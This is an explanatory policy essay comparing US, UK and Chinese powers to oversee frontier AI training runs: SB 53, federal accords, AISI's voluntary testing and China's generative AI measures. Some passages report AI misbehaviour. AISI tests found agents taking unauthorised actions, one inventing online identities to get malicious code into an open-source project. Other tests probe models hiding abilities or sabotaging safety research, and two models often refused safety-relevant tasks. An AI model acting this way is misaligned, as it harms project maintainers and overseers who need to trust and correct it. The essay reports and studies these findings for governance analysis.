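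Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, the developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The state may learn about a powerful unreleased model this way. But the developer does not have to announce a training run, and its report on a particular model is due only when it deploys that model to others.

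California's incident rules also have a gap during training. Theft of a model's parameters counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a company whose half-trained model was stolen might not have to report it, whereas signatories of the EU's Code of Practice would. California does require a report when a model deceives its developer to subvert controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. That could happen during a training run, although a company might argue that a model whose training has used fewer than 10^26 operations so far is not yet a frontier model.

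SB 53 protects employees who report serious dangers, which could give the state information that the company withholds. It does not let officials inspect a training run or order a company to stop one. The Attorney General can only sue for fines, including when a company breaks its own framework. A company that had promised to stop training at a certain level of risk could therefore be fined for continuing, but the law does not require companies to make that promise.

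The RAISE Act creates an office in New York's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The version the legislature first passed would have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Later amendments removed this prohibition, which applied to release and not to training.

### Federal measures in 2026

The federal government has mostly asked for cooperation. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 directed agencies to design a voluntary review of models with advanced cyber capabilities. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that participating companies give the government up to 30 days to examine a new model before they share it with other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. Developers can ask whether a model still under development qualifies, so officials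 may learn of some models early. But the order says its section on the review cannot be used to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing models, according to Alston Privacy's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*.

NIST also has testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that give it access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements did not cover every frontier company or require the results to be public. It warns that the new review will have similar gaps if major developers decline to take part.

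Ten days after signing the order, the administration compelled Anthropic to suspend all access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models by foreign nationals, including those working for Anthropic in the United States, as Chen (2026) reported in *Anthropic is complying with a government order*. The directive relied on export controls, and PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026) describes the threat of prosecution behind it. Anthropic complied but disputed the reasons. Egan (2026), a former legal adviser at the State Department and the National Security Council, called the controls "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

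The directive concerned finished models. Export law can also apply within a company, because it treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export. If the government applied such a directive to a model in training, the developer might have to take its foreign researchers off the project, which could stall training at a company that depends on them. But a developer with enough American staff could continue, and it is uncertain whether the courts would accept this use of export law.

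On 29 September, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists internal controls, audits and board oversight among the accord's terms. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026).

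Congress has passed no statute on training frontier models. Senators from both parties were preparing a safety bill in September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026), but there were no new laws by 2 December. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027. Steven Cohen of Columbia University said in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) that they would try to regulate AI and that the administration would veto their legislation.

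Pre-emption, where federal law overrides state laws on the same subject, is another obstacle. A 2025 attempt to block state AI laws without replacing them with federal rules failed in Congress. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so SB 53 remains binding unless Congress or a court displaces it.

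### The proposal for a power to block training

In October 2026, Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill that would let the government block a model's release or use. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) gives the conditions, which closely resemble SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. The government would need to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, arising from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading control. Independent evaluators, whom the companies could pay, would report such a risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing their assessment. The draft would also pre-empt some state laws.

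On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which opposes a general pause in AI development but proposes legislation to slow it down. In passages that Stanton quotes, Amodei wants companies to assess the risks whenever they begin training or internally deploy a frontier model. He also wants the government to be able to block releases and "internal frontier training/deployments" that present an unacceptable risk, through a defined procedure that prevents arbitrary or secret decisions. "Unacceptable" is a looser test than the draft bill's imminent risk of mass casualties. A looser test may be necessary for training, since the danger from an unfinished model will seldom be imminent, but it gives officials more discretion.

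Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei also wants federal law mainly to set minimum requirements, with states free to go further in most areas. The proposal is good evidence of how little current law provides. Anthropic had just delayed its next pre-training run by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, but no American regulator had clear power to make a competitor do the same.

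David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture". VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, quote the argument that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of such rules, while businesses building the many small custom models cannot. Sacks had made a similar point about the October draft, which set its threshold at 10^25 operations. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he expected that threshold to eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

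Falling costs make this a reasonable worry about a fixed threshold of 10^25. Legislators could largely address it by using SB 53's combination of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, although safety advocates would object that small models can be dangerous too. The worry applies much less to a power to block training at the few companies that can afford the largest runs. Sacks conceded in October that some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable if limited to "true frontier companies".

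## The United Kingdom and China: voluntary and compulsory checks before release

The United Kingdom and China both examine advanced models before the public can use them. British officials need the developer's consent to examine a model. In China, a developer that wants to offer a chatbot to the public must first complete a security assessment and file details of the service with the authorities.

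### How the AI Security Institute gets access

The British government founded the AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023, after an international summit at Bletchley Park, and first called it the AI Safety Institute. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the new name in UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). He said the institute dealt with serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud. The OECD's directory of AI policies classifies it as an advisory body in *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026).

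AISI's access to models began with a testing agreement that companies made at Bletchley. By May 2024 AISI had tested one frontier model before its release, and by the end of 2025 it had tested more than 30 models, some already public. It now has continuing arrangements with individual companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. AISI attributes their cooperation to the quality of its tests, which cover cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, and whether a model hides its abilities from examiners.

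AISI can get more access to a model than a customer has. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) describes 122 cyber tests in July 2026 for which AISI switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the models' full abilities. In ten of the tests, agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took unauthorised actions. One agent invented online identities and tried to persuade the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code.

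AISI came closest to examining a model in training when it tested a "pre-release snapshot" of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic supplied as part of their collaboration. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether this and three other models would sabotage safety research while acting as coding assistants in a simulated AI laboratory. They confirmed no sabotage, but the snapshot and another model, Sonnet 4.5, often refused to help with safety-relevant tasks.

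The snapshot already worked as a coding assistant and gave opinions about the research it would help with, so its pre-training and much of its post-training must have been over. It still resembled a checkpoint, in that Anthropic could have changed the model after the test. AISI's list of its published work up to October 2026 contains no test of a model partway through pre-training. The institute does study training methods. In October 2026, for example, it found that filtering the pre-training data of open protein models was an effective safeguard, though later fine-tuning might undo it. Such research could improve a developer's next training run, but it doesn't let officials examine that run.

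### What AISI cannot require

AISI has no statutory powers, so unlike the European Commission, it cannot demand access to a model or fine a provider that refuses. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a House of Commons report of 18 November, points out that under a voluntary arrangement a company can keep a new model from AISI until it is released, stay silent about an incident, or do nothing when AISI disputes its view that a model is safe.

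The company that starts its trillion-parameter run on 10 March 2027 would therefore not have to notify AISI. If AISI learned of the run and considered it dangerous, it could advise the company and warn ministers, but it could not stop the training or delay the release.

In October 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told Parliament that the UK government had spent the previous weeks working with the laboratories and the US government "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). He confirmed that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The same day, in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), he asked companies not to release systems whose risks they could not adequately control, but he had no law to enforce the request.

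Narayan has said that copyright law already makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model in the UK, which in any case lacks the necessary data centres and energy (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, called this an overstatement. Training on copyrighted material is lawful with a licence, and a developer without one mainly risks a civil claim from the copyright owners. The owners must also show that the training happened in Britain. Getty Images dropped its claim over the training of Stability AI's image model because it had no evidence of that.

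A court might order an infringer to stop, but its purpose would be to protect the owner's property, whether or not the model was dangerous. A developer that had licensed all its data could train a dangerous model without breaching copyright.

### The promised legislation

Labour won the 2024 election on a manifesto that promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". A year later, an MP asked whether the government would give AISI statutory powers. Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, replied for the government that existing regulators should supervise most AI systems "at the point of use", and did not promise AISI any powers. The financial regulator, for instance, would deal with AI in banks, and the medical regulator with AI in diagnosis.

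Westminster Brief reproduces a Commons exchange from May 2026 in which the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds asked Narayan whether it was time to review the voluntary approach. She said AISI's testing had not prevented the chatbot Grok from producing more than three million sexualised images. Narayan answered that existing law already made some of those images illegal. When the Liberal Democrat spokesperson asked where the AI bill was, Narayan pointed to the government's plan for AI and economic growth.

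By August, Narayan had become slightly more open to legislation. eWeek reports that he defended voluntary testing, noting that AISI already had access to recent models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before deployment, but did not rule out legislation. At the Labour Party's autumn conference, he said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". In his 12 October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), he promised to legislate "wherever necessary".

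The government has since chosen to amend a cybersecurity bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* dates the amendment to 19 October and presents it as a way to learn how AI incidents happen and stop them from recurring, with the details left to later regulations. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the clause much more broadly, to mean that ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models, and punish those that refuse. The bill could cover a developer as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company used its model.

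If Smith is right, the clause would give Britain its first compulsory power to inspect frontier developers. The power would apply only if an essential service used one of the developer's models, so it would probably not cover a company training its first model. The regulations would determine whether officials could ask an established supplier about its next model.

Other proposals go further. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* describes a bill from the Labour MP Alex Sobel that would make it a crime to develop AI capable of overriding the authorities, and would monitor and restrict the steps leading to it. The bill would cover training, but bills from individual MPs very rarely become law. Kelly (2026) reports in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* that members of the House of Lords have called for emergency powers to shut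 down dangerous systems. On 18 November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that the UK still had no legislative framework for frontier AI. The gaps it lists include weak controls on training and internal deployment and the lack of any power to halt deployment.

### The argument over a British regulator

The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research group, called for a dedicated regulator in July 2026. It argued that AISI can identify a risk but nobody is responsible for acting on it, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The proposed regulator could compel access for testing, set conditions for release and intervene when it identified harm. Parliament could draft the right of access to include training checkpoints. The other two powers, as MLex summarises them, seem designed for finished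 models.

The government's case is partly practical, since AISI sees the main American models without a statute and a company that fears a penalty may share less. Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, takes this objection seriously and proposes keeping AISI and the regulator separate, with strict limits on what they tell each other. He also sees a risk in relying on goodwill. Companies now get useful testing for free, but once AISI has told a company about a new danger, that knowledge could support a negligence claim against the company. The companies with the most dangerous models may then have the strongest reason to avoid testing.

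Regulation could also delay or prevent the release of models in Britain. Smith cites a finding by the Centre for the Governance of AI that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the EU. These figures are a reason for caution about rules on release, but less reason for caution about a duty to give notice of training, which need not delay any product.

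Regulating AI at the point of use cannot cover training, because a model in training has no users for a sector regulator to supervise. The stronger argument against a British power to stop training runs is that few would happen in Britain. A British regulator could keep an American model out of the British market, but it would need the US government's help to stop the training run. The main exception is Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, though the chips it uses may be abroad.

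### China's rules for public services

China has many more frontier developers than the UK, and it has binding rules for them. The most important are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other government bodies issued in July 2023. Under Article 2, they apply to services that generate text, images or other content for the public in mainland China. They do not apply to companies and research institutions that develop or use the technology without offering such a service.

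The exemption looks deliberate, because the April 2023 draft covered the "research and development" of products meant for the public as well as their use, and the final version dropped those words. A company can therefore train a frontier model and use it in-house, or sell access only abroad, without coming under the Measures.

Once a company offers a public service, some of its duties also apply to earlier training. Under Article 7, it must use data and base models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, obtain consent for personal information where the law requires it, and improve the accuracy and diversity of its data. The article expressly covers both pre-training and later "optimisation training". Article 8 adds rules for the people who label data.

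Under Article 19, officials inspecting a service can require the provider to explain the source, size and type of its training data, its labelling rules and how its algorithm works. The provider must also give them technical and data support. Nothing in American law goes this far into the content of training, but officials inspect services, so they would normally see the data after the model had been trained on it.

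Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing for services that can influence public opinion or mobilise the public, which in practice includes general chatbots. Both procedures come from older internet rules. The provider carries out the security assessment itself and submits a report before launch, under regulations from 2018. Regulations from 2022 also require it to file details of its algorithm within ten working days after the service starts. The Cyberspace Administration has built on these procedures to create a stricter process for generative AI, in which officials test the model themselves and must accept the filing before the service can launch. They had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024. A company that builds an app on a model officials have already accepted goes through a simpler registration with the Administration's local office.

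### One chatbot from data collection to approval

National standard GB/T 45654-2025, in effect since November 2025, sets out what a provider should check. The "T" means it is recommended, but a company that ignored it would have trouble with its filing, because the security assessment uses the same tests.

Suppose a company in Beijing wants to train a chatbot. Before collecting from a website, it samples the content, and if more than 5% is illegal or harmful, it should leave the site out. After collecting from a site, it repeats the check on the collected material. It then tests the whole collection, trains the model and tests the model's answers.

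| Check | Minimum sample | Pass mark | Limit for this company |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable | 160 bad items |
| Training data, by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable | 400,000 bad items in 20 million |
| Answers to test questions | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable | 100 bad answers |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | 95% refused | 15 answered |
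| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused | 15 refused |

The company draws the first set of test questions from a bank of at least 2,000, which covers 31 risks. Many of the risks are political, such as endangering national unity, and others include discrimination and breaches of privacy. The test in the last row penalises a model that passes the other tests by refusing everything.

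The sampling detects common problems well but often misses rare ones. If 5% of the documents were bad, a random sample of 4,000 would contain about 200 of them and would almost certainly fail. If one document in 10,000 explained how to make a pathogen more dangerous, the collection would hold 20,000 such documents, but the manual sample would most likely contain none or one, and the company would pass in either case.

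The company sends its provincial cyberspace office a self-assessment, its labelling rules, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. The office tests the model and forwards the application to the national administration. If the model's answers fail, the company can usually fine-tune the model or add filters and try again, without repeating pre-training.

The company does not have to announce its training run at any point in this sequence. If it trained the trillion-parameter model between March and July 2027, it could do all the data checks privately in February and make its first filing in August. Under the standard, developers should treat output safety as a main measure of quality during training, but they apply that measure themselves.

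### Legal powers over the run itself

Article 14 contains the Measures' only duty to change a model through training, and it applies to models already in service. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, correct the problem by means such as retraining, and report to the authorities. If a provider breaks the Measures and no other law sets a penalty, Article 21 lets the authorities issue warnings and order the provider to correct the breach. If the provider refuses or the case is serious, they can suspend the service, but the company could still train its next model.

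China's amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, mentions AI for the first time. Its new article commits the state to supporting research, training data and computing infrastructure, and to strengthening ethical rules, risk monitoring and safety supervision. It does not require developers to report training runs. The amendments also raised the maximum fine for the most serious breaches of network security to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million), far below the €600 million the EU could fine a company with €20 billion in turnover.

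Regulations from 2018 allow Chinese police to enter data centres to inspect their network security. These inspections concern matters such as protection against intrusion. Police might find a training run in progress, but the rules contain no standard for judging an unfinished model.

China's research ethics rules come closer to regulating training. Since December 2023, the trial Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review have required institutions to get approval for certain research before it starts. The measures' list of sensitive work includes developing algorithmic models that can mobilise public opinion. For listed work, outside experts must review the institution's decision, and the institution must register the project on a national platform within 30 days of approval. Its ethics committee can later suspend or end the project.

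Under a literal reading of these rules, the state could learn of a chatbot project months before its release. But the rules set no computation threshold, a project may include many training runs, and the committee that can stop the work is the developer's own. Projects may also be exempt from the outside review if another approval procedure already covers ethics. In August 2025 the industry ministry published draft rules that would adapt the system to AI.

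The Science and Technology Progress Law, one of the statutes to which Article 21 refers, gives the responsible department a broader power to order the correction of research that endangers national security, harms the public interest or violates research ethics. The department can end the research if it uses public money or has produced illegal gains. An official could probably use this law against a dangerous training run, even one outside the Interim Measures, but would first have to know about the run and decide that it met one of these vague conditions.

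### Informal authority

Chinese officials can also influence companies without citing a legal power, because developers depend on the state for licences, contracts and access to chips. The approval process shows some of this influence. In July 2024 the *Financial Times* reported that officials were testing models' answers on politically sensitive subjects. It quoted an employee whose company had failed its first attempt without a clear explanation and had to ask other companies what to change, in a process that took months.

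There is also some evidence that Chinese authorities influence training. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025, citing unnamed sources, that the authorities had encouraged DeepSeek, one of China's leading developers, to train its next model on Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's. After persistent technical problems, DeepSeek reportedly went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's to run the model. If the report is accurate, officials affected how a frontier developer trained a model before it had anything to submit for approval, though they aimed to reduce dependence on American chips and DeepSeek was able to change course.
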